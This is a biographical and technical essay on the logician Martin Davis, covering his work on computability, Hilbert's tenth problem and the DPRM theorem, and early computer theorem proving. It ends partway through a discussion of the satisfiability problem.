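# Martin Davis (1928–2023): his work in logic and his views on computing

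## Davis's life and his case for computability as a subject of its own

Martin Davis (1928–2023) was an American logician who spent most of his career at New York University. He studied what mechanical procedures can and cannot do. Logicians had made that question precise in the 1930s, before anyone had built an electronic computer, and the subject developed as part of logic. Davis thought it deserved to be a subject of its own, and in 1958 he published one of the first textbooks to treat it that way. He also proposed the conjecture that led to the solution of Hilbert's tenth problem, a question about equations in whole numbers. He helped develop a procedure that is still at the core of programs for testing logical formulas.

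### Post, Church and the ideas of the 1930s

Davis came from a Polish Jewish immigrant family in the Bronx and entered the tuition-free City College of New York in 1944. Emil Post was the teacher who mattered most to him there. In the early 1920s, Post had anticipated results that Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published a decade or more later (De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues, *Martin Davis*, 2025). In his third year, Davis and a fellow student persuaded Post to supervise their reading in logic. The course ended after a few weeks, when Post, who had a manic-depressive illness, broke down in the excitement of a discovery. Post returned the following year, and he and Davis discussed logic at length. In *From Logic to Computer Science and Back*, an autobiographical essay finished in 1997, Davis wrote that he absorbed Post's "belief in the overriding importance of the computability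 concept", and especially of Turing's version.

Turing's version, from 1936, is the Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by fixed rules. Each machine is a finite list of instructions, so one can number them all 0, 1, 2 and so on. Turing also described a universal machine, which can carry out the program of any other Turing machine. Church, at Princeton, had meanwhile proposed defining the calculable functions as the "recursive functions", which one specifies by equations, and Turing proved that the two approaches pick out the same functions.

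The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a mechanical procedure can. Nobody can prove it as a theorem, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal notion. The evidence for it is that quite different attempts to define the notion, including Post's, all arrived at the same class of functions. In the interview excerpted in *Martin Davis on P vs NP, from the AMS Notices* (2008), Davis described the thesis as a very successful account of what is calculable in principle, ignoring limits on time and memory.

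Much of Davis's work turns on the difference between two kinds of set. A set of whole numbers is decidable if some algorithm answers, for every number, whether it belongs. It is listable if some algorithm can print its members one after another, perhaps forever and in no particular order. Every decidable set is listable. The converse fails, and the standard counterexample, which Calvert, Harizanov and colleagues (2024), in *In Memory of Martin Davis*, set out in a few lines, is the halting set:

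H = {e : machine e halts when its input is the number e}

H is listable. A program can run machine 0 on input 0 for one step, then machines 0 and 1 on their own numbers for one more step each, then machines 0, 1 and 2, and so on, printing each number as soon as its machine halts. This eventually prints every member of H.

Suppose H were decidable. An algorithm could then list the numbers outside H too, by checking 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn. A machine that runs this listing and stops if its input appears would halt on exactly the numbers outside H. This machine has some number k. If machine k halts on input k, then k is in H by definition, but machine k halts only on numbers outside H. If it does not halt on k, then k is outside H, but machine k halts on every number outside H. Both cases are contradictory, so no algorithm decides H. Logicians call such a problem unsolvable, meaning that no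 single algorithm answers all its yes-or-no questions correctly.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 is closely related. In its modern form, it states that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that an algorithm can list, leaves some arithmetical statement neither provable nor refutable. A slightly weaker version follows from the halting set H. A program can search through all the proofs of such a system and print e whenever it finds a proof that machine e never halts on input e. If the system proves only true statements, the program lists only numbers outside H. It cannot list all of them, because they do not form a listable set. So some machine runs forever on its own number, and the system can prove neither this fact nor its negation, which is false.

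### The thesis of 1950

City College had no graduate school, so Davis chose between Wisconsin, where Stephen Kleene would have supervised him, and Princeton, where he could work with Church. Post advised Princeton. Davis disliked its gentility, which clashed with his working-class background, and he finished his doctorate in two years. In his dissertation, *On the Theory of Recursive Unsolvability*, he thanked Church for reading the manuscript several times and offering criticism, but he credited his whole point of view on the subject to Post.

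De Mol and colleagues divide Davis's thesis into three parts. In one, he recast Kleene's theory of recursive functions and showed that it was equivalent to Post's rules for rewriting strings of symbols. Another contains his first results on Hilbert's tenth problem. The third is on degrees of unsolvability, which he had considered the safe topic.

Some unsolvable problems are harder than others, and Kleene had found a way to rank them. "Machine e halts on input e" means that *there exists* a number of steps within which it stops, and anyone can check a proposed number by running the machine. "Machine e halts on every input" takes two quantifiers, because it means that *for every* input *there exists* such a number. Kleene showed that each further alternation of "there exists" and "for every" makes it possible to define new sets. Post had found another way to reach the same levels, using Turing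 machines with access to an oracle, a device that answers any question about membership in some set S. The halting problem for machines with an oracle for S is called the jump of S, and none of those machines can solve it. If one starts from the empty set and takes jumps repeatedly, each jump leads to the next of Kleene's levels.

Could the ladder go on past all the finite levels? Davis's construction has a simple first step. Call the sets on the finite levels K(0), K(1), K(2) and so on, and form a new set K(ω) by the rule

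2^a · 3^b belongs to K(ω) exactly when a belongs to K(b).

An oracle for K(ω) can answer any membership question from any finite level, so K(ω) is harder than all of them. Taking further jumps gives K(ω+1), K(ω+2) and so on, which are then gathered into K(ω·2), and the process continues. The labels are ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. Davis assigned a set in this way to each notation in Kleene's system for naming ordinals.

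An infinite ordinal has many names, which correspond to different ways of combining the levels beneath it. If the difficulty of the resulting set depended on the name, a level would not determine a single degree of unsolvability. Davis proved that the name makes no difference for ordinals below ω², that is, for every level of the form ω·n + m. Clifford Spector, a student of Kleene's, proved this for every ordinal in Kleene's system about five years later. Kleene had given Spector the question and warned him that Davis was working on it. Davis recalled that he had not been, and he considered Spector the more powerful mathematician. Logicians now call the whole structure the hyperarithmetical hierarchy, and Calvert and colleagues place it at the core of present-day computable mathematics.

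### A computer across the street

In the autumn of 1950 Davis took a junior post at the University of Illinois, and the next spring he taught a course on recursive functions. He began with Turing machines, designing them for particular tasks and writing their instructions on the blackboard. Edward Moore, who was auditing the course, came up after class to show him how to improve one of these programs, and mentioned that the university had "one of those machines" across the street. Moore meant the ORDVAC, an electronic computer that engineers at Illinois were finishing for the US Army. Until then Davis had not considered that Turing's abstract machines might have anything to do with real computers.

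Davis first went to see the ORDVAC some weeks later, because he faced being drafted for the Korean War and the Control Systems Laboratory, a military research group on campus, offered him an exemption. His job was to write a program with which the computer would navigate a hundred airplanes in real time. The machine had about five kilobytes of memory and no assembly language or compiler, so Davis wrote everything in binary. To make a loop, he had to have the program change the addresses in its own instructions. The project was hopelessly ambitious for 1951, but he enjoyed the programming, and it made him rethink the course he had just taught. He began to see Turing machines as a mathematical model of actual computers, and he planned a book that would develop the theory to show this connection. His lectures to colleagues at the laboratory became a rough draft of the first part.

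He then spent 1952 to 1954 as a visiting member of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, on a grant from the Office of Naval Research. He worked at Bell Labs in the summer of 1953 under Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon had built a universal Turing machine with only two internal states, and he wanted to know exactly what makes a machine count as universal. Before a universal machine can imitate another machine, somebody has to translate the other machine's program and input into a form it can read. The worry was that a clever enough translation might do all the computation itself.

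Davis's answer, which he published in two short papers in 1956 and 1957, sets outputs aside and considers only halting. For a machine M, let δ(M) be the set of all starting configurations from which M eventually halts. M is universal if every listable set W reduces to δ(M), in the sense that some computable function σ satisfies

x belongs to W exactly when σ(x) belongs to δ(M).

The function σ is the translation. Because it has to be computable, it cannot by itself settle membership in an undecidable set such as H, so for those sets the answer must depend on how M behaves. A machine with a decidable halting problem therefore cannot be universal, since otherwise one could decide H by translating the question and checking whether the machine halts. Davis proved that any machine that meets the definition can simulate all the others. Turing had exhibited one universal machine, and the definition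 let mathematicians make statements about all of them. Calvert and colleagues connect this with the later theory of Ray Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov, who measured the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They connect the ideas but do not trace the link through anyone's reading of Davis's papers.

### *Computability and Unsolvability*

The book took seven years. Davis rewrote the chapter on logic many times because he wanted a coherent account that would not grow into a logic textbook, and the Institute's typists struggled to read his handwriting. He also moved three times, to the University of California at Davis in 1954, to Ohio State in 1955, and in 1956 to the Hartford Graduate Division of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, which taught engineers from a nearby aircraft company. Friends predicted that a place with no research ambitions would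 end his career as a mathematician, but it suited him very well, and the office staff there finally produced a clean typescript.

Publishers' readers disagreed about the manuscript. One derided the link Davis proposed with actual computers and compared the manuscript unfavourably with a recent book by Kleene, though by Davis's account the two did not overlap much. McGraw-Hill sent it to the logician Hartley Rogers, who praised it warmly and wrote a long, detailed critique. The firm published *Computability and Unsolvability* in 1958, in a series on information processing and computers.

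Davis built the theory up from Turing machines, which he defined in Post's manner, as rules for rewriting strings. He then applied it to algebra, number theory and logic, and finished with advanced topics that included the hierarchy from his thesis. The algebraic application shows that the method can settle questions that are not about logic or machines. It concerns finite lists of rules that permit certain strings of letters to be swapped for others. Post had proved that, for some such lists, no algorithm can tell for any two strings whether some chain of swaps leads from one to the other. He treated the successive states of a Turing machine as strings and its instructions as swaps, so that an algorithm for strings would also solve the halting problem.

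Davis chose the word "computability" over "recursive function theory", the name that specialists then used and that he had used in his dissertation. The older name comes from one particular formalism, Church and Kleene's, whereas Davis described his subject in the preface as the existence of "purely mechanical procedures for solving problems". In the same preface, which MacTutor's *Martin David Davis* reprints at length, he wrote that universal Turing machines confirm the belief of people who work with computers that one all-purpose computer can run any program that any other digital computer could run, given enough time and memory. He then took up a stronger claim that he sometimes heard, that one can program a computer to do anything that can be made completely precise. That claim is false, because one can state precisely the task of finding out whether an arbitrary program will run forever,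 but no program performs it.

Reviewers mostly liked the book. Calvin Elgot found the exposition readable and well motivated. Spector, in a review that MacTutor also quotes, welcomed its "convincing arguments that the fundamental definitions are natural rather than arbitrary", which Davis had been trying to provide. Louis Kattsoff doubted that the book was an introduction, since it did not start students from scratch. When Dover reprinted it in 1982, the computer scientist David Harel called it one of the few classics of his field. Michael Stob, reviewing the same reprint, complained that the text was twenty-five years out of date but recommended it for its new appendix on Hilbert's tenth problem.

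### Tarski's objection

While Davis was teaching at the University of California, Davis, in the mid-1950s, the mathematicians at Berkeley invited him to give a talk, and he used it to argue that computability theory was an autonomous branch of mathematics. In the discussion afterwards, Alfred Tarski, who led the Berkeley logicians, "took strong exception", as Davis recalled in a passage that De Mol and colleagues quote. Tarski held that computability belongs to the theory of definability, the study of which sets one can define in a given language, and that definability is part of mathematical logic.

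Davis's case rests on treating logic as one of several fields to which computability applies. The book accordingly has a chapter on logic alongside those on algebra and number theory. During his years at the Institute, he had also come to see incompleteness as an application of computability. He noticed that any formal system assigns to each listable set a second set, containing the numbers that the system can prove lie outside the first. If the first set is undecidable, the second must omit some of the numbers outside it, so the system is incomplete. This argument uses almost no logic. Gödel's further theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, also became a statement about applying the assignment repeatedly. Davis summoned the courage to explain this to Gödel, who was not interested.

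But Tarski had a good argument too, and Davis's own thesis illustrates it. Kleene's levels classify sets by the number of quantifiers in their definitions. Post's jumps produce the same levels from the halting problems of machines. If the two descriptions agree level by level, no theorem can settle which subject contains the other, and Davis later called Tarski's view equally valid. He even retitled his autobiographical essay *My Life as a Logician* when he expanded it in 2016.

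Davis's view of computability as a subject of its own has held up well, judging by where the subject's problems come from. Questions such as Shannon's about universal machines did not come from the study of definability. Computer scientists later modelled their classes of feasible and infeasible problems on the categories of computability theory, with little need for the rest of logic. It is harder to say how much of this to credit to Davis. Calvert and colleagues write that he contributed significantly to the recognition of computability as an autonomous branch of mathematics, and De Mol and colleagues call the 1958 book a founding text of computer science. Several of these writers were his students or co-authors, but Harel's verdict on the reprint is similar.

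### New York, Berkeley and the honors

By the time the book appeared, Davis was spending his summers with the philosopher Hilary Putnam, working on Hilbert's tenth problem and on proofs by computer. He had begun the work on computer proofs in 1954 with a program for simple arithmetic. He visited New York University in 1959–60, taught at Yeshiva University until 1965, and then joined NYU's Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences, where he stayed until he retired in 1996. He was a founding member of its computer science department in 1969 and chaired it from 1988 to 1990, which confirmed his dislike of administration. He wrote the textbook *Computability, Complexity, and Languages* (1983) with Elaine Weyuker. His *Applied Nonstandard Analysis* (1977) introduces Abraham Robinson's method for making the use of infinitely small quantities rigorous. He supervised 25 doctoral students, edited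 the papers of Post and other founders of the field, and wrote on the history of computing. After retiring, he moved to Berkeley and became a visiting scholar at the university there.

Davis won three prizes for explaining Hilbert's tenth problem, and published accounts disagree about which article won which. MacTutor attributes the Chauvenet Prize to an article in the *American Mathematical Monthly*, while the NYU Courant obituary attributes it to an article on nonstandard analysis. According to Davis, whose account is the most reliable, his 1973 *Monthly* article won the Lester R. Ford Award (1974) and the Leroy P. Steele Prize (1975). He shared the Chauvenet Prize (1975) with Reuben Hersh for their *Scientific American* article on the tenth problem. The Mathematical Association of America reprinted that article in its collection of Chauvenet papers, which supports his account. Davis was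 elected to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 1982 and held a Guggenheim fellowship in 1983–84. He received the Herbrand Award for work on automated deduction in 2005, and the American Mathematical Society named him one of its first fellows in 2012.

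## Hilbert's tenth problem and Davis's conjecture

In 1900, at a congress in Paris, David Hilbert presented a list of 23 problems. The tenth is about Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations with integer coefficients, to be solved in integers. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Hilbert asked for a process that would determine "in a finite number of operations" whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. Mathematicians already had methods for special kinds of equation, and he was optimistic about a general one. In *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*, Koymans and Pagano (2026) connect this optimism with his wider hope of mechanizing all of mathematics.

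Someone who found such a process could have presented it without defining exactly what a process is, but proving that none exists requires a definition, and logicians had none until the 1930s. In 1944 Post wrote that the problem "begs for an unsolvability proof", and Davis longed to find one. He thought this was foolish, since he was no expert in number theory and had a dissertation to write, but he couldn't keep away from the problem.

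### Sets defined by equations

Davis studied equations in which some letters are parameters and the rest are unknowns. A Diophantine set is the set of parameter values for which a given equation has a solution. He let the unknowns range over the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, …) instead of all the integers. This makes no difference here, because every natural number is a sum of four squares, and one can therefore replace each natural-number unknown with the sum of the squares of four integer unknowns.

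The composite numbers form a Diophantine set. The equation

a = (x + 2)(y + 2)

has a solution exactly when a is the product of two numbers that are both at least 2. Davis's own example is a version of what number theorists call Pell's equation:

(x + 1)² − d(y + 1)² = 1

If d is a positive perfect square, the left side is a difference of two positive squares, which cannot equal 1. For every other d the equation has a solution, though even the smallest may be large. For d = 2, x = 2 and y = 1 is a solution, but for d = 61 the smallest possible value of x + 1 is 1,766,319,049. The equation therefore defines the set that contains 0 and every positive number that is not a perfect square.

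Every Diophantine set is listable, because a program can try all combinations of parameters and unknowns and print the parameters whenever the equation holds. Davis conjectured the converse, that every listable set is Diophantine. If he was right, Hilbert's problem is unsolvable:

1. The halting set H is listable but undecidable. By the conjecture, some polynomial p has the property that e belongs to H exactly when p(e, x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 has a solution.
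2. Suppose Hilbert's process existed. Given any number e, one could write out the equation p(e, x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 and use the process to find out whether it has a solution.
3. This would decide H, which no algorithm can do. So the process does not exist.

The conjecture is stronger than this argument requires. De Mol and colleagues point out that the argument would still work if parameters, but not unknowns, were allowed as exponents. An expression such as x^e becomes an ordinary power once the parameter e has a value. Anatolii Maltsev later suggested this easier approach.

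### Reasons for and against the conjecture

Davis's main evidence was that Diophantine sets resemble listable sets. If p = 0 and q = 0 define two Diophantine sets, then pq = 0 defines their union, and p² + q² = 0 defines their intersection, provided the two equations use different letters for their unknowns. The union and intersection of two listable sets are likewise listable, but the complement of a listable set need not be, as H shows.

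Davis was excited to find that the complement of a Diophantine set is not always Diophantine, just as the complement of a listable set is not always listable. Putting "there exists" in front of a Diophantine definition always gives another Diophantine set. If complements of Diophantine sets were always Diophantine, the same would be true of "for every", because "for every x" means "there is no x for which not". Every set in Kleene's hierarchy would then be Diophantine and hence listable, but many of them are not listable. So some Diophantine set must have a complement that is not Diophantine, although the argument gives no example of one.

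This is thin evidence, because finite sets also have finite unions and intersections but not finite complements, and they are clearly different from the listable sets. The conjecture also had some very odd consequences, including a polynomial that generates the primes. Matiyasevich, who completed the proof, called the conjecture Davis's "daring hypothesis".

Julia Robinson, a mathematician in Berkeley, had begun by trying to show, at Tarski's suggestion, that the powers of 2 are *not* a Diophantine set. Because the powers of 2 are listable, a proof would have refuted Davis's conjecture. When she could not find one, she started looking for equations that define the powers instead. She found that she could construct a Diophantine definition of the relation c = a^b from any single Diophantine equation with two parameters, one of which grows exponentially as a function of the other.

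Robinson presented this work at the 1950 International Congress of Mathematicians at Harvard, where she and Davis met. She later remembered him saying that he could not see how it would help with Hilbert's problem, "since it was just a series of examples". In one account, which De Mol and colleagues quote, Davis repeats the story at second hand and calls the remark "surely one of the more foolish statements I've made in my life". In his autobiographical essay, however, he wrote that he did not want to believe he had said it. Robinson also remembered him giving a ten-minute talk on Diophantine sets at the congress, but he had actually spoken about the hierarchy from his thesis, so he took comfort in thinking she might have been wrong about the remark too. Their approaches did differ, since Davis wanted a general form for all listable sets that was as close as possible to a Diophantine definition,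 while Robinson wanted Diophantine definitions of particular sets.

### The normal form and the work with Putnam

In the summer of 1949 Davis had proved that every listable set S has a definition of the following kind, now called the Davis normal form:

a belongs to S exactly when there exists a y such that, for every k ≤ y, there exist x₁, …, xₙ with p(a, k, y, x₁, …, xₙ) = 0.

Without the words "for every k ≤ y", this would be the conjecture. For any fixed y, one could remove them by writing a separate equation for each k, with its own unknowns, and adding the squares. But the number of unknowns would then grow with y, and a polynomial has a fixed number of them. Gödel's earlier methods could produce definitions with many "for every" clauses, so reducing them to one was an advance. Church was disappointed that the result was not stronger. Davis agreed with him but had no idea how to remove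 the remaining clause.

The proof in Davis's thesis used Post's string-rewriting systems. When he published the theorem in 1953, he replaced it with a proof by an anonymous referee, who combined many "for every" clauses into one. De Mol and colleagues presume that the referee was Raphael Robinson, Julia's husband, who soon showed that four unknowns x₁, …, x₄ are always enough.

Hilary Putnam found a way to approach the remaining clause in 1957, when he and Davis spent five weeks at a logic institute at Cornell. A suitable number u exists for every k ≤ y exactly when there is a suitable *sequence* u₀, …, u_y. The Chinese remainder theorem lets one store a whole sequence in a single number, as the remainders left when that number is divided by a series of divisors. If no two divisors have a common factor greater than 1, one can always find a number that leaves the required remainders. With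 the divisors 3, 5 and 7, for example, 23 encodes the sequence 2, 3, 2. The remainder of a sum or product depends only on the remainders of the numbers being added or multiplied, so one can test a polynomial equation on all the terms at once by calculating with the single number. Gödel had used the same coding, and so had Davis in obtaining his normal form. Davis and Putnam used it to show that every listable set would be Diophantine if two fairly simple relations were, which reduced the whole conjecture to those two relations.

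They could not show this, and in the summer of 1959 they tried something easier. Following Robinson, they allowed unknowns as exponents, as in 2^x + y³ = z^w, and set out to prove that such equations define every listable set. Putnam later wrote that he had never been so absorbed in a mathematical problem. The work was hard, and Davis later admitted that they had not done all of it in the easiest way. At one point they used calculus to handle a sum of fractions.

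They succeeded, but only by assuming that there are arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions of primes. For example, 5, 11, 17, 23, 29 is a progression of five primes. Most mathematicians believed the assumption, but nobody proved it until Ben Green and Terence Tao did in 2004. Their proof makes the 1959 argument valid as it stands.

Davis and Putnam sent their paper to Robinson, who replied that she was "very pleased, surprised, and impressed" and believed she could do without the assumption. Her first proof used a known theorem about how often primes occur, on average, in an arithmetic progression. While writing it up, she simplified it to use only the most basic facts about primes. Davis and Putnam withdrew their own paper, and the three published the result together in 1961. They proved that every listable set has an exponential Diophantine definition, so no algorithm can test all exponential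 Diophantine equations for solutions. Matiyasevich later showed that even the basic facts about primes were unnecessary, because any large enough divisors without common factors would work.

### Robinson's condition and Matiyasevich's proof

The remaining task was to express exponentiation by a polynomial equation. By Robinson's theorem of 1950, it was enough to satisfy the condition that Davis and Putnam named JR, after her initials. It asks for a Diophantine set of pairs (a, b) such that

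- b < a^a for every pair in the set, and
- for every k, some pair in the set has b > a^k.

In other words, b must grow faster than any fixed power of a, but not too fast. Many mathematicians doubted that a polynomial equation could produce such growth. The 1961 paper's reviewer in *Mathematical Reviews* guessed, in effect, that JR was false, and Robinson herself lost faith in it.

Davis kept trying. During summers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, he printed tables of Fibonacci numbers and solutions of Pell's equation and searched them for patterns. He also found a curious equation:

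9(x² + 7y²)² − 7(u² + 7v²)² = 2

Davis's equation has the obvious solution x = u = 1, y = v = 0. Davis proved that if it has no others, JR is true. Robinson told him that she could see for the first time how someone might prove JR, but that his equation seemed to require "an infinite amount of good luck". Other mathematicians then found further solutions. Davis's reasoning would still work if there were only finitely many solutions, but in 1997 he wrote that whether the number is finite was still an open question.

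Early in 1970, a colleague phoned Davis to tell him that Yuri Matiyasevich, a 22-year-old Russian, had proved Julia Robinson's hypothesis (JR) using the Fibonacci numbers. Davis had been predicting, half in jest, that a clever young Russian would do it.

The Fibonacci numbers are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each term from the third onwards is the sum of the two before it. They grow at the right speed, by a factor of roughly 1.6 at each step. An equation can easily identify them, since natural numbers x ≤ y are neighbours in the sequence exactly when (y² − xy − x²)² = 1. Expressing that a number is the *n-th* Fibonacci number Fₙ is harder, because this equation contains no information about position. Matiyasevich linked the numbers to their positions using the fact that if the square of F_m divides Fₙ, then F_m divides n. For example, F₄ = 3 and F₁₂ = 144, which is divisible by 9,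 and the position 12 is divisible by 3. An equation can express that one number divides another, so he could use this fact to constrain n. It took a good deal more ingenuity to show that the relation b = Fₙ is Diophantine.

This theorem concerns only one sequence, but it settled Hilbert's problem because Robinson had shown that one such relation yields exponentiation, and she, Davis and Putnam had shown that exponentiation yields every listable set. Mathematicians call Davis's conjecture, now proved, the DPRM or MRDP theorem, after Davis, Putnam, Robinson and Matiyasevich.

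Robinson sent Davis notes on a lecture about the proof, and he worked out the details from their brief outline. He then wrote a version of his own, which he presented in New York on 10 March. It replaces the Fibonacci numbers with the solutions of

x² − (a² − 1)y² = 1,

a form of Pell's equation that Robinson had used in 1950. For a = 2 the first solutions in positive integers are (2, 1), (7, 4) and (26, 15). These also grow exponentially, and a similar rule about squares gives access to their positions. Davis used this version in his prize-winning 1973 exposition. It has been useful for more than teaching: Alexandra Shlapentokh, a former student at NYU who works on the problem over other number systems, writes in the memorial article by Calvert and colleagues that Davis's method and its generalizations served her in many papers.

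### What the theorem implies

Some of the consequences are as strange as the doubters feared. Suppose p(a, x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 defines a set S, and consider the polynomial

(a + 1)(1 − p²) − 1.

If p is 0, the polynomial's value is a. Otherwise 1 − p² is zero or negative, so the value is negative. So as the variables run through the natural numbers, the polynomial's non-negative values are exactly the members of S. Because the primes are listable, some polynomial has exactly the primes as its non-negative values. James Jones and three colleagues wrote out one with 26 variables in 1976.

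Davis extended the unsolvability result in 1972. Hilbert had asked whether an equation has any solutions, but one can also ask whether it has exactly one, an odd number, or infinitely many. Davis proved that no algorithm answers any yes-or-no question about the number of solutions, apart from trivial ones whose answer is always yes or always no. For every nontrivial question, the answer for some finite number m of solutions differs from the answer for infinitely many. Given an equation, one can construct a second that has exactly m solutions if the first has none, and infinitely many if the first has any. Answering the question for the second equation would therefore show whether the first has any solutions, so an algorithm for the question would solve Hilbert's problem.

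The theorem also lets mathematicians restate some famous conjectures as claims that a polynomial equation has no solution. In a paper of the 1970s, Davis, Matiyasevich and Robinson showed how to construct such an equation for the Riemann hypothesis. This hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the primes are distributed. The construction works because the hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that every natural number passes a certain computable test. The numbers that fail form a listable set, so the theorem guarantees an equation for them. Similar equations exist for Goldbach's conjecture and for the consistency of the usual axioms of set theory. The negative answer to Hilbert's problem therefore seems almost inevitable, since the process he asked for would have settled all these questions mechanically.

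The Riemann equation has no solutions. It is a translation of the Riemann hypothesis and does not make the hypothesis any easier to prove. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community ran its own check and confirmed it the next day. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages.

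### Other kinds of number

The answer to Hilbert's tenth problem may change if solutions can come from a larger number system R that contains the integers. The usual strategy is to find a polynomial equation over R that defines the integers inside it. Every question about integer solutions can then be translated into a question about solutions in R, so an algorithm for R would solve Hilbert's original problem.

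Most of the work has concerned the rings of integers of number fields. A number field is formed by adding roots of polynomials, such as √2 or √−1, to the rational numbers, and its ring of integers is its counterpart to the whole numbers. For √−1, this ring consists of the numbers a + b√−1 with a and b whole. Jan Denef used Pell's equation in 1980 to settle many cases, but his method works only for fields that involve no imaginary numbers. In 2002 Bjorn Poonen replaced Pell's equation with elliptic curves, which have the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Points on such a curve can be added together, and the curve's rank is the number of independent points from which one can build infinitely many others. Poonen's method needs a curve of rank 1 over the rationals whose rank does not increase over the number field. In 2010 Barry Mazur and Karl Rubin showed that the integers are definable in all these rings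 if an unproved conjecture about ranks is true.

In *Hilbert's tenth problem via additive combinatorics* (2024), Koymans and Pagano constructed suitable curves without that assumption. They proved that the answer is negative for every infinite ring whose elements can all be built from a finite list by addition, subtraction and multiplication. These rings include the ring of integers of every number field. In January 2025, Alpöge, Manjul Bhargava, Wei Ho and Ari Shnidman proved the number-field case by different methods.

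The rational numbers are not covered, because no finite list can supply all their denominators. An algorithm for deciding whether equations have integer solutions would give one for rational solutions, but the reverse is unclear, so the negative answer of 1970 does not rule out an algorithm for rational solutions. The usual strategy is to find a polynomial equation that defines the integers inside the rationals. If Mazur's conjecture about the shape of the set of rational solutions is true, no such equation exists.

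In 2010 Davis proposed a new conjecture for attacking the problem, using the simple sets that Post had introduced in 1944. A simple set is listable, and infinitely many numbers lie outside it, but no algorithm can list infinitely many of those numbers without including a member of the set. An equation defines a simple set if it has a solution in natural numbers exactly when its parameter belongs to the set. If such an equation has no rational solutions for infinitely many parameter values, all those values lie outside the set. An algorithm that decides whether equations have rational solutions could list them, which is impossible for a simple set, so no such algorithm would exist. This argument does not require a definition of the integers.

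The question was still open in 2025. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, by an unreleased AI model, that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has rational solutions either. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the proof is 62 pages long and also avoids defining the integers. The proof relies on two other new theorems from the same release, one about elliptic curves and one in the related theory of modularity. Nobody had confirmed these two theorems by 10 October, when *On mass-produced math* was written. A catalogue of the release, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), also lists work on a sharper form of Davis's original conjecture, in which the equation has at most one solution for each value of the parameter.

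## Proofs by computer and the satisfiability problem

In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger found an algorithm that decides any statement about the integers that involves only addition. It removes the quantifiers one at a time. For example, "there exists an x with x + x = y" becomes "y is divisible by 2". No algorithm can decide every statement that uses both addition and multiplication.

In the summer of 1954 Davis, who had learned to program on the ORDVAC, implemented Presburger's algorithm on the vacuum-tube computer at the Institute for Advanced Study. He had first considered Tarski's algorithm for the algebra of the real numbers, but thought it too difficult for a first try. Even the simpler program used all five kilobytes of memory and could handle only very easy statements. In *The Early History of Automated Deduction* (2001), Davis wrote that its "great triumph" was a proof that the sum of two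 even numbers is even. About twenty years later, Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that the running time of any such algorithm must grow faster than exponentially in the worst case. Davis said he would presumably have hesitated if he had known this.

The preface to a 1983 anthology of early papers in the field calls this "what appears to be the first computer generated mathematical proof". The description is fair if running a decision procedure counts as a proof, although the program did not derive its theorem from axioms.

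### Logic or imitation

Around the same time, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" applied to whole statements. The program started from the axioms in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* and imitated a person looking for a proof, for example by working backwards from the theorem to easier subproblems. Davis later summed up his own approach as "Use mathematical logic" and the Logic Theorist's as "Simulate people", in slogans quoted by De Mol and colleagues.

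The argument for simulating human mathematicians was that they find shortcuts, whereas a program that searches blindly, applying every rule to every axiom, soon has far too many formulas to handle. But nobody could explain how mathematicians find these shortcuts, while logicians had spent decades reducing reasoning to standard forms on which one could base a program.

The logician Hao Wang compared the two approaches on the Logic Theorist's own problems. Newell, Shaw and Simon had given it the first 52 theorems of *Principia*, and it proved 38. Wang (1960), in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, reported that a program based on standard logical methods proved all 52 in under five minutes. His program proved one theorem in about three seconds, while the Logic Theorist took twelve minutes. Newell, Shaw and Simon had argued that purely automatic methods would need thousands of years for this theorem,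 but they were considering a method that generates all possible proofs in turn. Wang thought it hardly fair to judge algorithms by such an inefficient one.

Wang's program was clearly better at proving theorems, even allowing for the different computers. But Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted a theory of human problem-solving, which Wang did not offer. Davis added in a 2011 mailing-list discussion, *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, that their program, unlike Wang's, gave proofs from the axioms in the style of *Principia*. In a paper for their program's 65th anniversary, Cláudia Nalon argues that some of its techniques and heuristics are still in use. Davis came to think that the two camps had talked past each other for years and that the most successful later systems drew on both.

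### What the National Security Agency wanted

In 1957 Davis and Putnam were looking for money so that they could spend their summers together. Putnam suggested a project on computer proofs in first-order logic, which they guessed would attract funding more easily than Hilbert's tenth problem. First-order logic adds to propositional logic the quantifiers "for every" and "there exists", along with symbols for objects, functions and relations. Given suitable axioms, it can express all mathematical reasoning. A formula is valid if it is true under every interpretation of its symbols. No algorithm can decide which formulas are valid, but a systematic search will eventually find a proof of any valid formula.

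Davis and Hilary Putnam planned to prove a statement by assuming its negation and deriving a contradiction. Suppose the negation says that for every x there exists a y with R(x, y). One can rewrite this as R(x, f(x)), where the function f picks a suitable y for each x. A program can then substitute particular terms for x, which gives R(a, f(a)), R(f(a), f(f(a))) and so on. These instances contain no quantifiers, so the program can test them using propositional logic. By a theorem of Jacques Herbrand, if the negation is contradictory, some finite set of its instances is contradictory too.

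The program therefore has to test longer and longer propositional formulas for contradictions. This is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Trying every combination is impractical, since even 60 variables have more than 10¹⁸ combinations.

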